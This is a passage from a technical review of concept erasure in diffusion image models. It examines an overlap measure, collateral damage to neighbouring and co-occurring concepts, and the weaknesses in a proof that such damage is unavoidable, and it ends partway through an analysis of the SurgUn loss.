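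6. κ̂ is the fraction of the target's vectors that have at least one neighbour's vector within ρ.

In symbols, with $S_u$ for the target's sample vectors, $N$ for all the sample vectors of its neighbours and $d$ for distance,

$$\hat\kappa = \frac{1}{|S_u|}\sum_{a \in S_u} \mathbf{1}\Big[\min_{b \in N} d(a,b) \le \rho\Big]$$

The bracket is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The distance is cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. The centres for horse and pony are 0.158 apart, barely more than the median distance of 0.15 between two horse prompts. The centre for castle is more than 0.65 from the centre for every animal.

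A toy example with ten points shows how the count works. Suppose each vector is a single number and distance is the absolute difference between two numbers. Five horse prompts give 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5, three pony prompts give 4, 6 and 8, and two donkey prompts give 7 and 9. Assume pony and donkey have both passed the neighbour threshold.

The ten gaps between pairs of horse points are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, with a median of 2, so ρ = 2. The horse points at 2, 3 and 5 each have a pony within that distance, but those at 0 and 1 don't. Three of the five horse points therefore overlap, so κ̂ = 0.6. The donkeys don't change κ̂, because the only horse point within that distance of a donkey is the one at 5, which already has a pony nearby. If donkey were the only neighbour, κ̂ would be 0.2.

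We can also compute κ exactly here if we treat these points as the whole of each region. After thickening by 2, the horse's region runs from −2 to 7, a length of 9, and the ponies and donkeys together cover 2 to 11. The overlap runs from 2 to 7, so κ is 5/9, or about 0.56. This value is slightly below the estimate κ̂, although Wang and colleagues describe κ̂ as a lower bound on κ. Looking at only a few neighbours does push the estimate down, as they say, but counting sample points instead of measuring volume can push it up.

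With the target's points and ρ fixed, a larger sample of neighbours can also raise κ̂, but never lower it. Extra pony prompts, for example, could produce a pony close enough to the horse point at 1 to count as an overlap, but they couldn't remove an overlap already counted.

### Dogs, horses and castles

With the standard settings, κ̂ is 0.89 for dog, 0.81 for horse and 0.27 for castle. Castle has six neighbours (fortress, palace, citadel, keep, manor and cathedral), one more than dog, so a long list of neighbours doesn't by itself produce a high value. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model stores subtypes of an animal in overlapping regions and different kinds of building in more separate ones.

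The horse's neighbours show how much this depends on which concepts count as part of the target. Mare alone covers 78% of the horse's samples, pony 72% and stallion 66%. Donkey covers 41%, zebra 30% and mule 22%. Adding the other six neighbours to mare raises κ̂ only from 0.78 to 0.81. For someone who regards mares, stallions, foals and ponies as horses, only the donkey, zebra and mule are left to protect. Together, these three could cover as little as 41% of the horse's samples, if zebra and mule cover only samples that donkey already covers, or as much as 81%. Wang and colleagues also tested "sunglasses", whose κ̂ is 0.99, but its neighbours include the synonym "shades".

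The estimate also changes with where and when one looks inside the model.

| Layer and denoising step | Castle | Cat | Horse | Bear | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle block, step 25 (standard) | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Middle block, step 10 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Middle block, step 40 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| An early upsampling layer, step 25 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
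| A later upsampling layer, step 25 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

At step 10 the castle scores 0.77, the same as the cat at step 25, possibly because the early steps fix coarse layout and a castle may look much like a palace at that stage. In a later upsampling layer, the castle has no measured overlap. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute values depend on choices such as the step and layer, and they base their claims on the ranking of concepts, which they find fairly stable. The castle comes last in four of the five rows. The order of the animals changes more often, so the gap between horse and bear may not mean much.

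The choice of model matters at least as much. In SDXL, κ̂ for castle is 0.72. For FLUX, Wang and colleagues had to measure a substitute for the cross-attention layer, which gave values near 1 even for unrelated concepts. They also found that SDXL's CLIP text encoder places nine of ten concepts in overlapping regions, while FLUX's T5 encoder shows no measurable overlap for any of the five main targets. Some of the overlap may therefore already exist in the text encoder's output, and some may arise only in the image network.

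Some of the published numbers don't fit the stated procedure in two ways. With 50 samples per concept, every estimate should be a multiple of 0.02, but 0.89, 0.81 and 0.27 aren't. Wang and colleagues also write that a stricter neighbour threshold cuts the castle's neighbours from six to one and leaves κ̂ at 0.27. But they report that no single neighbour covers more than 12% of the castle's samples, so κ̂ could be at most 0.12 with one neighbour. Neither problem removes the large difference between castles and animals at the standard setting, but both are reasons not to rely on the second decimal.

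The neighbour search, which Wang and colleagues describe as automatic, only chooses among ten candidates that they supply. If unlearning "horse" damages a concept that isn't on the list, κ̂ won't reveal it.

### Checking every pair

Benitez Pereira and colleagues avoid that limit by testing how unlearning each concept affects every other concept in its group. The groups were 100 people, 100 dog breeds and 100 scenes, such as "ocean" and "football field". They unlearned each of the 300 concepts separately from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with three methods, which gave 900 models. The methods were UCE; SPARE, which trains the model to generate a chosen substitute; and MUNBa, which treats forgetting and retention as two sides in a bargaining problem. Each model then generated images of all 100 concepts in its group with four random seeds, for a total of 360,000 images.

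Benitez Pereira and colleagues tested whether four measures of similarity that take little compute could predict which other concepts unlearning would damage. The measures were based on the concepts' names, their pictures, the model's internal activations and a list of annotated attributes. They compared these with five measures of damage, including the drop in CLIP score, which rates how well a picture matches its prompt. No measure of similarity predicted any kind of damage well across all three groups and all three methods. A non-linear model that combined several predictors did no better than the best single one.

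SPARE on scenes was one of the single cases where similarity predicted damage better. Across 9,900 pairs, CLIP similarity correlated with the change in a picture's features at r = −0.278. The negative sign means that more similar scenes were damaged more, but the correlation accounts for only about 8% of the variation in damage.

Similarity did much better at identifying the scenes harmed most. For each of the 100 scenes, Benitez Pereira and colleagues found the other scene with the most similar activations and checked whether it was among the five that lost most in CLIP score when the first was removed. With SPARE, this was true in 56 cases, while about five would be expected by chance. When they removed the indoor ice rink, for example, the five scenes that lost most were the hockey arena, ski slope, indoor wrestling ring, outdoor velodrome and boxing ring.

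These results are compatible. Most of the 99 other scenes have little in common with the target, and their small changes are probably mostly noise, which weakens a correlation over all pairs. The few scenes close to the target still stand out. So activation similarity can help decide which concepts to check first, at least for scenes under SPARE, but it can't predict how much damage to expect and could still miss the most damaged concept. It worked less well in the other two groups, and for MUNBa it was barely better than chance overall.

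This does not refute κ̂, which differs from all four measures. κ̂ summarises how much of a target its neighbours cover, whereas Benitez Pereira and colleagues try to predict the damage to each individual concept. Wang and colleagues find that damage to neighbours tends to rise with κ̂ from one target to the next. The average damage from erasing a target could therefore be predictable even if the damage to a particular neighbour is not.

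Benitez Pereira and colleagues also report a mistake in their experiment. The original and unlearned models should draw each picture from the same random seed, so that any difference comes from unlearning. For people and scenes they used different seeds and noticed only after generating the images, so they corrected the error only for dog breeds. Part of the measured change for people and scenes is therefore the ordinary difference between two random pictures, especially in measures that compare images directly, pixel by pixel or by structure. Both −0.278 and 56 out of 100 come from scenes, and the true figures could be stronger, because extra noise normally hides a relationship. But the error can't fully explain the poor prediction, because similarity also did worse for breeds, where the seeds were correct.

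A smaller experiment suggests why similarity alone is a weak guide. SPARE uses a retain set, a collection of pictures the model trains on so that it doesn't forget them. Benitez Pereira and colleagues unlearned "football field" twice, once with only sports scenes in the retain set and once with none. Without sports scenes, the CLIP score for indoor basketball courts fell by 15.5 points. With them, it fell by less than 0.1. The score for the football field itself fell by about 15 points both times. The basketball court was equally similar to the football field at the start of both runs, so the retain set must have made the difference. A concept can therefore be very similar to the target and remain almost unharmed. The experiment covers only one target and one method, and it doesn't show whether the football field would come back under less direct prompts.

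Damage can also depend on the wording of the prompt. In one session, SPARE replaced the football field with the moon, and moons then appeared in pictures of basketball courts for most prompts, but asking for a crowded court produced normal pictures. If that holds more widely, some retained concepts are still in the model even though their usual prompts no longer produce them correctly, and the same may be true of an unlearned target.

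Occasionally, similar concepts even got slightly better. Benitez Pereira and colleagues found a significant relationship of this kind for 2.7% of the concepts. They say this could be due to chance, which seems likely given how many relationships they tested.

### Concepts that appear alongside the target

Unlearning can also damage a concept that doesn't resemble the target. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, study concepts that tend to appear in the same images as the target. Prompts for Van Gogh's style often produce stars, and prompts for a tench, a European fish, often produce fresh water. A model that has unlearned Van Gogh's style should still be able to draw stars.

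Kim and colleagues measure this by prompting the unlearned model for the co-occurring concept. They then use CLIP to compare each picture with that concept's name and the names of 80 unrelated everyday objects. The score is the share of pictures for which CLIP ranks the correct name first.

The original model scores 0.89 for stars. Removing Van Gogh's style lowers this to 0.77 with ESD, 0.31 with STEREO and 0.05 with MACE, a method that combines many small edits. For fresh water, the original model scores 0.95. Removing the tench lowers this to 0.83 with ESD and 0.62 with STEREO, but with SalUn it is 0.96. The method of Kumari and colleagues keeps the score for stars at 0.90 and leaves Van Gogh's style in only 2.4% of ordinary test images, though adversarial prompts often bring the style back. Damage to co-occurring concepts is therefore common, but a method can stop the target's name from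 producing the target without causing such damage.

These scores need some caution because they cover only one co-occurring concept per target and depend on CLIP. They agree well with human counts of the same concepts (r = 0.905). But when Kim and colleagues replaced CLIP with a similar model, SigLIP, in a test on another target, AdvUnlearn went from 0.36, the second-lowest score, to 0.80, the highest. They write that the order of the methods stays consistent, but their table contradicts this. A score as low as 0.05 for stars is hard to dismiss, but small differences between methods may depend on which model is used for scoring.

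Kim and colleagues suggest that models such as CLIP may place co-occurring concepts in overlapping regions. ESD's loss is another possible cause, because it trains the model away from the whole difference that the name "Van Gogh" makes to the noise prediction. If the name also makes starry skies more likely, that difference includes stars, and the loss doesn't separate them from the brushwork.

*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) starts from a similar diagnosis. It removes a concept by suppressing one direction in the space of cross-attention values, and argues that the obvious direction can mix features specific to the target with visual structure that other concepts need. It therefore uses a small set of retained concepts to calculate a direction that avoids the shared structure. This worked best for targets that were easy to separate from the retained concepts. For targets that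 were harder to separate, erasing more still meant preserving less.

To find the concepts that need protecting, Kim and colleagues start from pictures of the target instead of a list of similar things. They use CLIP to find the words in its vocabulary that best match each picture, and the words that come up most often become candidates. They then cluster the candidates and discard the cluster closest to the target and the one furthest from it. A second filter removes any remaining words that are still too close to the target. The rest go into the retain set, and the whole search takes under two minutes.

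The search can find concepts such as stars, which a list of painters would miss. But it also discards the words closest to the target, which means treating them as part of the target. This is sensible for "Vincent", which Kim and colleagues want to remove along with Van Gogh. If the target is "cat", the same step might well discard "kitten". The user would then have taken a side, without noticing, in the disagreement between EraseBench and Wang and colleagues over whether "kitten" should be erased along with "cat".

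For a horse, this kind of search would probably find jockeys, saddles and racetracks. None of these is among the seven neighbours that Wang and colleagues use to calculate NP for the horse, or among the unrelated controls in CP. They do appear in the prompts for IRR, so a method that ruins pictures of jockeys would improve its IRR without affecting either retention score.

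## Why overlap may force a cost, and how strong the proof is

Wang and colleagues argue that no method can avoid the kind of damage described so far, which would mean it isn't just a fault of existing methods. They present a proof that if a target's activations overlap with those of other concepts, any model that reliably stops drawing the target must also disturb the others, and that the smallest possible disturbance grows in proportion to the overlap κ. If they are right, the least possible damage from removing "dog" will always be greater than from removing "castle".

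Their experiments give this prediction moderate support. The proof is much weaker, because one of its steps fails in their own setup and because it bounds something other than damage to images.

### The theorem and its proof

Let $\Phi(p)$ be the activation that prompt $p$ produces at the probed layer of the original model, and let $g(p)$ be the probability that the resulting picture contains the target, such as a horse. $\hat{\Phi}(p)$ and $\hat{g}(p)$ are the same quantities in the unlearned model.

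The unlearned model is ε-robust if $\hat g(p) \le \varepsilon$ for every possible prompt, including descriptions of a racetrack and prompts that an attacker has searched for. It achieves γ-preservation if

$$\mathbb{E}_p\,\|\hat\Phi(p) - \Phi(p)\|_2 < \gamma$$

The average is over prompts for retained concepts, with each concept weighted equally, and the double bars mean straight-line distance. A small γ means that unlearning hardly moved the activations of retained concepts.

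Wang and colleagues then make two assumptions. The Lipschitz assumption is that the chance of getting a horse can't change much unless the activation moves. For some constant $L$, any two prompts $p$ and $p'$ satisfy

$$|g(p) - g(p')| \le L\,\|\Phi(p) - \Phi(p')\|_2$$

and the same holds if either side of the comparison, or both, comes from the unlearned model. The minimum-displacement assumption is that erasure moves every activation in the horse's region by at least some distance $\Delta > 0$. From these they derive

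$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

The proof goes as follows.

1. Take a prompt whose activation lies in the horse's region. It yielded a horse before unlearning, which Wang and colleagues take to mean that $g(p) = 1$. After unlearning, $\hat g(p) \le \varepsilon$, so the probability has fallen by at least $1-\varepsilon$.
2. By the Lipschitz assumption, the activation must have moved by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. This is a value for $\Delta$.
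3. Other concepts occupy a fraction κ of the horse's thickened region. Assume that at least the same fraction of retained prompts have activations in this shared part.
4. Assume that those activations also move by at least $\Delta$.
5. If a fraction κ of the retained prompts move by at least $\Delta$ and no distance is negative, the average is at least $\kappa\Delta$, which is at least $\kappa(1-\varepsilon)/L$.

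Wang and colleagues compared hundreds of pairs of prompts on the original model and found no pair that needed an $L$ above 0.174. If no prompt may yield a horse more than 5% of the time, every activation in the horse's region must move by at least 0.95/0.174, or about 5.5. For the horse, κ̂ is 0.81, so the average movement over retained concepts must be at least 4.4. For the castle, κ̂ is 0.27 and the minimum is about 1.5.

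Rearranging the bound gives a lower limit on ε, $\varepsilon \ge 1 - L\gamma/\kappa$. If the average movement stays at 2, ε for the horse can't be lower than 0.57, so we can't rule out prompts that still yield a horse more than half the time. For the castle, the right-hand side is negative, so the bound imposes no limit.

An impossibility result follows as a corollary. Setting ε to 0 gives $\gamma \ge \kappa/L$, which is above zero whenever κ is, so perfect erasure and perfect preservation can't coexist. (The strict inequality in the definition of γ-preservation means that even the original model fails it at γ = 0, but replacing < with ≤ fixes this.)

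### Does the donkey have to move?

If a donkey prompt's activation lies in the shared part of the horse's region but the prompt never yields a horse, the prompt already satisfies ε-robustness, so there is no obvious reason to move its activation. Wang and colleagues justify step 4 by "continuity of the displacement field", meaning that nearby activations should move by similar amounts. But the movement depends on the prompt as well as the activation. For example, an edit to the cross-attention matrices can change the key and value for "horse" far more than those for "donkey". Even if the movement varied continuously, it could fall to zero within the distance ρ by which they thicken the region.

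Under the Lipschitz assumption, two prompts can have exactly the same activation in the original model only if they are equally likely to produce the target. If a donkey prompt and a horse prompt shared an activation, the right-hand side of the inequality would be zero, so both would have to yield horses equally often. The assumption therefore rules out the case that makes the theorem interesting.

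More generally, a prompt that yields a horse with probability $g$ has to move by at least $(g-\varepsilon)/L$. The bound requires no movement from a prompt that never yields a horse, so it covers only prompts that at least sometimes do. Prompts for mares and stallions must therefore move, which is unsurprising because mares and stallions are horses, but the proof gives no reason why prompts for donkeys should.

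This also weakens step 1 a little, because the horse's region includes prompts that only sometimes yield a horse. The original model produces a horse in 75.5% of its images from the context prompts for "horse". At that rate, the minimum movement drops from 5.5 to about 4.1.

### A share of volume is not a share of prompts

Step 3 appears in the appendix as a "mass–volume regularity" assumption, which Wang and colleagues say holds when each concept's activations are spread roughly evenly over its region. But an even spread doesn't imply step 3, because the two ratios involved have different denominators. κ is the volume of the overlap divided by the volume of the horse's region. If retained prompts are spread evenly, the share of them in the overlap is the overlap's volume divided by the volume of all the retained concepts' regions.

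In the earlier one-dimensional example, the horse's region had length 9, the ponies and donkeys together covered another 9, and the overlap was 5, or 5/9 of each. Suppose we add a castle whose region also has length 9 but lies far away. κ is still 5/9, but the retained concepts now cover 18, so only 5/18 of their prompts fall in the overlap. Each further unrelated concept reduces this share but leaves κ unchanged.

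The difference is large in practice. Wang and colleagues work with 65 concepts, so forgetting the horse leaves 64, seven of which are neighbours. All concepts have equal weight, so prompts for neighbours make up 7/64, or 11%, of the average. Suppose all of these prompts fall in the overlap and, as Wang and colleagues argue, other concepts contribute almost nothing. The share is then 11%, not the 81% that step 3 needs, and the minimum average movement drops from 4.4 to 0.6.

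The paper's measurements allow a rough check of the theorem. When STEREO removes "horse", it moves the activations of neighbours by about 9 and those of two controls, castle and car, by 2.1. If the other 57 retained concepts move as little as the controls, the average across retained concepts is about 2.9. At STEREO's IRR of 7.5% for the horse, the theorem requires at least 4.3. We would expect this shortfall if step 3 were wrong, but it doesn't refute the theorem, because other animals probably move more than cars do, and IRR is an average whereas ε has to cover the worst prompt.

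Defining γ over neighbours only would be closer to what Wang and colleagues measure in their experiments. This would raise the share but wouldn't make it equal to κ.

### Could another layer tell them apart?

The theorem concerns one layer at one denoising step. Text enters a U-Net at many layers, and skip connections carry information around the middle block, so the rest of the network might separate two concepts that look alike at the probed layer. Wang and colleagues accept that the probed activation doesn't determine the image, but they reply that $L$ describes the whole network and accounts for whatever else changes along with that activation.

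The drawback is that a larger $L$ lowers the bound. Suppose the activations for a horse prompt and a donkey prompt were only 0.5 apart, and the horse prompt always yielded a horse while the donkey prompt never did. $L$ would have to be at least 2, and the horse's bound would fall from 4.4 to under 0.4. If the activations coincided, no finite $L$ would work.

Their tests on the original model swapped in anything from a synonym to an unrelated concept, and the chance of generating a concept changed smoothly with the activation. But step 2 compares the original model with an unlearned one on the same prompt, and they didn't estimate $L$ for that comparison. An edit that acted only after denoising step 25, where they read the activation, could change the picture without changing that activation.

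SEOT, which alters the text embedding during generation, may be a real example. Wang and colleagues left it out of their main displacement measurements because its effect didn't measurably reach the layer they used. Yet its UA on the castle is 98%. If SEOT also barely moves that layer when the prompt names a castle, the assumptions don't hold for it.

All six fine-tuning methods tested move horse activations by between 6 and 16, and they move the activations of neighbouring concepts more than those of control concepts. This is good evidence about how those methods behave, but it doesn't show that every successful method has to behave the same way.

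### When overlap does force damage

Linear regression makes it easier to see what a valid argument would need. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) analyses a model that unlearns a single data point by gradient ascent, and counts as collateral damage only losses that retraining without the point would have avoided. The model's prediction for an input $x$ is $w \cdot x$. The gradient of the squared error at the deleted input $x_f$ is a multiple of $x_f$, so the weights move along $x_f$. The prediction for any other input $x$ then changes in proportion to $x \cdot x_f$, with the most damage to inputs that overlap with the deleted one.

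A different method can avoid this damage. Suppose the deleted input is (1, 1) and a retained one is (1, 0). If gradient ascent adds (0.5, 0.5) to the weights, the prediction changes by 1 for the deleted input and by 0.5 for the retained one. Adding (0, 1) instead produces the same change for the deleted input and none for the retained one. The inputs overlap equally in both cases, so the damage came from the direction of the update.

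In a linear model, damage is unavoidable only when the deleted input is a weighted sum of retained ones. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both retained, keeping their predictions unchanged also keeps the prediction for (1, 1) unchanged. A proof for diffusion models would similarly need to show that no available change to the weights affects horses without affecting donkeys, which partial overlap at one layer doesn't establish.

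*Machine Unlearning Under Retain–Forget Entanglement* (Cheng et al., 2026) uses a more elaborate version of this idea. The method first raises the model's loss on the data to be forgotten while preserving accuracy on less related data. It then projects the gradient to restore accuracy on closely related retained examples without undoing the forgetting. Cheng et al. report better removal and retention than existing methods. This suggests that earlier methods damaged retained knowledge more than necessary, though it doesn't show that the damage can be avoided entirely.

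Other attempts to prove a limit don't fill the gap. Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, had already claimed that the minimum loss of fidelity rises with entanglement, but they only sketch a proof and don't specify the function relating the two. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) studies how much information a representation can keep when erasure is perfect, which is a different problem from changing the weights of an image generator.

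### Does damage rise with overlap?

Overlap could predict damage even if the proof fails. The fairest comparison is between targets that a method has erased about equally well. STEREO allows this comparison because its UA is between 93% and 100% on all five main targets. The table compares STEREO's NP and the average movement of neighbours' activations with κ̂. The ratios are κ̂ divided by that movement, multiplied by 1,000.

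| Target | STEREO's NP | Movement of neighbours | κ̂, middle block | Ratio | κ̂, layer where movement was measured | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 31.96% | 75.9 | 0.27 | 3.56 | 0.39 | 5.14 |
| Cat | 27.60% | 234.2 | 0.77 | 3.29 | 0.36 | 1.54 |
| Horse | 14.71% | 233.4 | 0.81 | 3.47 | 0.61 | 2.61 |
| Bear | 13.75% | 240.9 | 0.82 | 3.40 | 0.91 | 3.78 |
| Dog | 1.81% | 257.0 | 0.89 | 3.46 | 0.76 | 2.96 |

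NP falls in the order that κ̂ predicts, and movement rises in the same order except that cat and horse swap places. AdvUnlearn's NP also falls in this order, from 83.10% for the castle to 63.05% for the dog, and so does SAeUron's, which covers only the four animals. The other four methods with published results on each target do not follow the order. ESD preserves the dog's neighbours better than any other target's, although it also erases the dog less thoroughly than most.

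Wang and colleagues also take the first column of ratios as a sign that STEREO operates at the bound, meaning that it disturbs neighbours by exactly the minimum amount. If so, $L$ would equal $\kappa(1-\varepsilon)$ divided by the movement, and it should be the same for every target. They get values between 0.0032 and 0.0035, a spread of 7.8%, compared with 24% to 57% for the other methods they measured.

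The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the four animals have similar κ̂ and similar movement and so act almost as a single data point. The remaining evidence is that both quantities are roughly three times as large for the animals as for the castle. The calculation also assumes that $L$ is the same for every target and that neighbours are representative of all retained concepts.

The theorem also needs κ̂ and movement to be measured at the same layer, but the κ̂ values come from the middle block, while Wang and colleagues measured movement in an upsampling layer. They report κ̂ for the upsampling layer too, and using it gives the ratios in the last column, where the largest is more than three times the smallest, so $L$ is no longer nearly constant. Wang and colleagues rely only on the ranking of targets, which may be fair for the claim that damage tends to rise with overlap,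 but whether $L$ is constant depends on the values themselves.

The inferred $L$ also doesn't match the 0.174 that they measured directly, which is about 50 times as large. They suggest that the smaller value is local to the horse's or dog's region and the larger one is global. But a Lipschitz constant has to cover the steepest change anywhere, so if the two values were comparable, the theorem would have to use the larger one, and STEREO would be far above the bound. The two values probably aren't comparable, because one comes from activations averaged over the image and the other from activations at every position.

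The castle result also fits this account poorly. STEREO destroys about two thirds of the model's ability to draw the castle's neighbours, even though the overlap is low. Wang and colleagues reply that the theorem gives only a minimum, which STEREO far exceeds on this target. That reply is reasonable by itself, but it conflicts with their calculation of $L$, which puts STEREO at the minimum on the same target.

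Movement is also a poor guide to damage. When ESD removes "dog", it moves the neighbours' activations by 235.4, not much less than STEREO's 257.0, yet its NP is 93.51% and STEREO's is 1.81%. For the castle, ESD moves them further than STEREO does (128.4 against 75.9) and still has an NP of 83.03%. The direction of movement presumably matters more than the distance. The Lipschitz assumption only sets an upper limit on how much a picture can change for a given movement, so even a correct lower bound on γ wouldn't be a lower bound on damage.

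### More targets and other models

A claim about the minimum possible damage is best tested on the method that does the least damage for each target, rather than on an average. Wang and colleagues later added five targets, but ran only ESD, SalUn, STEREO and EraseDiff on them. EraseDiff is a fine-tuning method that tries to balance erasure against retention. The next table gives the highest NP for each target among results with a UA of at least 90%.

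| Target | κ̂ | Highest NP | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 98.2% | SEOT |
| Snake | 0.37 | 81.3% | ESD |
| Fish | 0.52 | 79.2% | ESD |
| Tree | 0.63 | 62.7% | SalUn |
| Butterfly | 0.66 | 73.1% | SalUn |
| Cat | 0.77 | 72.4% | AdvUnlearn |
| Horse | 0.81 | 71.4% | AdvUnlearn |
| Bear | 0.82 | 67.4% | AdvUnlearn |
| Car | 0.83 | 16.0% | STEREO |
| Dog | 0.89 | 63.1% | AdvUnlearn |

This is perhaps the best evidence for their view. The castle and the snake, the two targets with the least overlap, are the only ones that can be strongly erased with an NP above 80%, and the figures mostly decline as overlap increases. The car's figure is very low because only STEREO erased it well and AdvUnlearn, the best method on all four mammals, wasn't run on it. STEREO's results alone show a similar pattern. Over all ten targets, the rank correlation between κ̂ and STEREO's NP is about −0.81,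 where −1 would mean a perfectly reversed order.

The slope is much shallower in the averages that Wang and colleagues emphasise for the added targets. NP averaged over the four methods falls about six points, from 65.0% for the snake to 58.8% for the car, as κ̂ more than doubles. Some of these runs barely erased the target (EraseDiff's UA for "tree" is 32.0%), so the averages aren't a good test of a theorem about robust erasure. There are only five targets, and Wang and colleagues call the correlations descriptive and not individually significant.

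SalUn's results on the added targets also look wrong. After it removes "car", IRA falls from 87.5% to 17.8%, yet NP is 66.8% and CP is 85.6%. Those NP and CP values imply that the neighbours kept two thirds of their accuracy and the controls kept most of theirs, so IRA should still be near 50% even if every other concept were lost. The entries for "tree" and "butterfly" depend on the same method, so they deserve less trust than the rest.

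The choice of neighbours might explain part of the trend, but it can't explain all of it. The dog's neighbours are all dogs, while the castle's include palaces and cathedrals, so removing "dog" thoroughly should by definition do more damage to its neighbours. But the snake's neighbours are all snakes, such as the cobra and the python, and ESD kept most of them while removing "snake" with a UA of 97.9%. The snake's NP is rather noisy, though, because the classifier recognised only 31.1% of the original model's images of the snake's retained concepts.

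On SDXL, Wang and colleagues tested ESD on three targets.

| Target | κ̂ in SDXL | UA | NP | ESD's NP on Stable Diffusion v1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.65 | 99% | 90.9% | 87.35% |
| Castle | 0.72 | 91% | 85.0% | 83.03% |
| Dog | 0.92 | 77% | 77.1% | 93.51% |

NP again falls as κ̂ rises. Stronger erasure can't explain this, because ESD erased the dog least. But three targets would fall in this order by chance one time in six. The castle overlaps more than the cat in SDXL and less in v1.4, so if overlap lowers NP, the order of their NP should reverse between the models. Instead, ESD preserves the cat's neighbours slightly better in both.

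We can't test the relationship on FLUX, because the substitute measure of overlap doesn't distinguish related concepts from unrelated ones. Erasure still damages neighbouring concepts there. When ESD erases dog, cat or castle, NP is between 35.6% and 40.5%, while CP stays above 95%. ESD erased the dog about equally well on all three models, but NP was 93.5% on v1.4, 77.1% on SDXL and 35.6% on FLUX. The settings differed, with 500 training steps on FLUX and 200 on the others, so newer models aren't necessarily more fragile.

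Dogs differ from castles in many ways besides overlap, which weakens all these comparisons. A stronger test would change only the overlap. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) describes such a test on language models. It trains six small models on English Wikipedia to separate biology from other knowledge to different degrees, then applies the same three unlearning methods to each. At the same level of forgetting, the damage to retained knowledge was about four times lower in the most separated model under two of the methods, and 1.3 times lower under the third. This is good evidence that shared representation helps cause collateral damage, at least in those models. However, the size of the effect depends heavily on the method, and the experiment doesn't establish a minimum amount of damage that every method must cause.

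### A limit on results, not an account of forgetting

Wang and colleagues' theorem is about how much else must have changed in any model that no longer draws the target. It applies whether training strengthened competitors, pushed the prompt away from the target or deleted the relevant weights. So although both arguments start from shared representations, the theorem can't support the claim by Ranjan and colleagues that forgetting is competition, and its failure wouldn't count against that claim.

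In practice, Ranjan and colleagues hope that well-chosen distractors will spare most retained concepts, while Wang and colleagues expect damage to retained concepts to increase with overlap whatever the training objective. SurgUn isn't among the thirteen methods that Wang and colleagues tested, so their results don't show which expectation is right for SurgUn. A direct test would be to remove "dog" with SurgUn, with a UA of at least 90%, and check whether NP on the same five neighbours exceeds 63.1%.

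## Writing an objective that makes other concepts compete with the target

Ranjan and colleagues expect well-chosen distractors to spare most retained concepts. Whether this is plausible depends on what their loss trains the model to do. For each target, SurgUn uses five pictures of the target and has the original model generate pictures of 100 distractors. The training prompt is always the target's, so "bird" is sometimes paired with a picture of a bird and sometimes with one of a candle.

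### The loss

Let $p$ be the target's prompt and $\hat\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, p)$ the noise that the model predicts in a noisy latent $x_t$ under that prompt. The loss compares this prediction with $\epsilon_d$, the noise that belongs to a distractor, and $\epsilon_u$, the noise that belongs to the target:

$$D = \mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,p)-\epsilon_d\|_2^2,\qquad U = \mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,p)-\epsilon_u\|_2^2$$

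$$\mathcal{L}_{SurgUn} = \log D - \log U$$

Training lowers this loss, so it shrinks the distractor error $D$ and raises the target error $U$. Since $\log D - \log U = \log(D/U)$, the loss depends only on the ratio of the two errors. Halving $D$ lowers the loss as much as doubling $U$.

For flow-matching models such as SANA, which predict a velocity, the errors become

$$D = \mathbb{E}\,\|v_\theta(x^d_t,t,p)-(z-x^d_0)\|_2^2,\qquad U = \mathbb{E}\,\|v_\theta(x^u_t,t,p)-(z-x^u_0)\|_2^2$$

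where $x_0^d$ and $x_0^u$ are the clean latents of a distractor and the target, and $x_t^d$ and $x_t^u$ are the same latents after mixing with the noise $z$. Each error needs its own pass through the network. $D$ is then the ordinary training loss for a picture of a candle with the wrong caption, "bird". $U$ is the ordinary training loss for a picture of a bird with the right caption, except that SurgUn raises it.

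### An ambiguity in the noise version

The formula for noise prediction is harder to interpret because its $x_t$ has no superscript, so we can't tell whether the model is given a noisy candle image, a noisy bird image or something else. The effect of the distractors depends heavily on which input is used.

| Input to the model | What $D$ trains the prompt "bird" to do |
|---|---|
| A noisy candle for $D$ and a noisy bird for $U$, in separate passes | Remove noise correctly from pictures of candles |
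| One shared noisy latent, with $\epsilon_d$ as the noise one would have to remove from it to leave a candle | Turn that latent into a candle |
| A noisy bird for both errors, with $\epsilon_d$ as the noise added to a separate candle | Guess random noise that the input contains no information about |

Under the last reading, the model would minimize its loss on $D$ by predicting zero, whatever the distractor shows. Candles and cheese would be interchangeable, and the number of distractors shouldn't matter. The number does matter in the experiments, so this probably isn't what the code does. If the bird and the candle also received the same random noise, $\epsilon_d$ and $\epsilon_u$ would be identical and the loss would always be zero.

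The paper gives conflicting evidence on the other two. Ranjan and colleagues write that flow matching "requires separate forward passes" because different latents lead to different trajectories, which implies that noise prediction needs only one. But different latents also lead to different noise predictions, so the same reason applies to both kinds of model. Their diagram of the method also shows two predictions, and the formula in their ablation has separate latents. Noise prediction therefore probably uses separate passes too, which would make the two versions of SurgUn the same in substance.

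### What the logarithm does

The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{SurgUn} = \frac{\nabla_\theta D}{D} - \frac{\nabla_\theta U}{U}$$

The logarithms divide each term's gradient by that term's current error. Without them, the loss would be $D - U$ and its gradient would be $\nabla_\theta D - \nabla_\theta U$.

Suppose for simplicity that the network has a single output. The gradient of a squared error $E$ with respect to that output has size $2\sqrt{E}$, which grows with the error, whereas the gradient of $\log E$ has size $2/\sqrt{E}$, which shrinks as the error grows. The invented errors below illustrate how both gradients change between the start of training and a later point when the model has become bad at birds.

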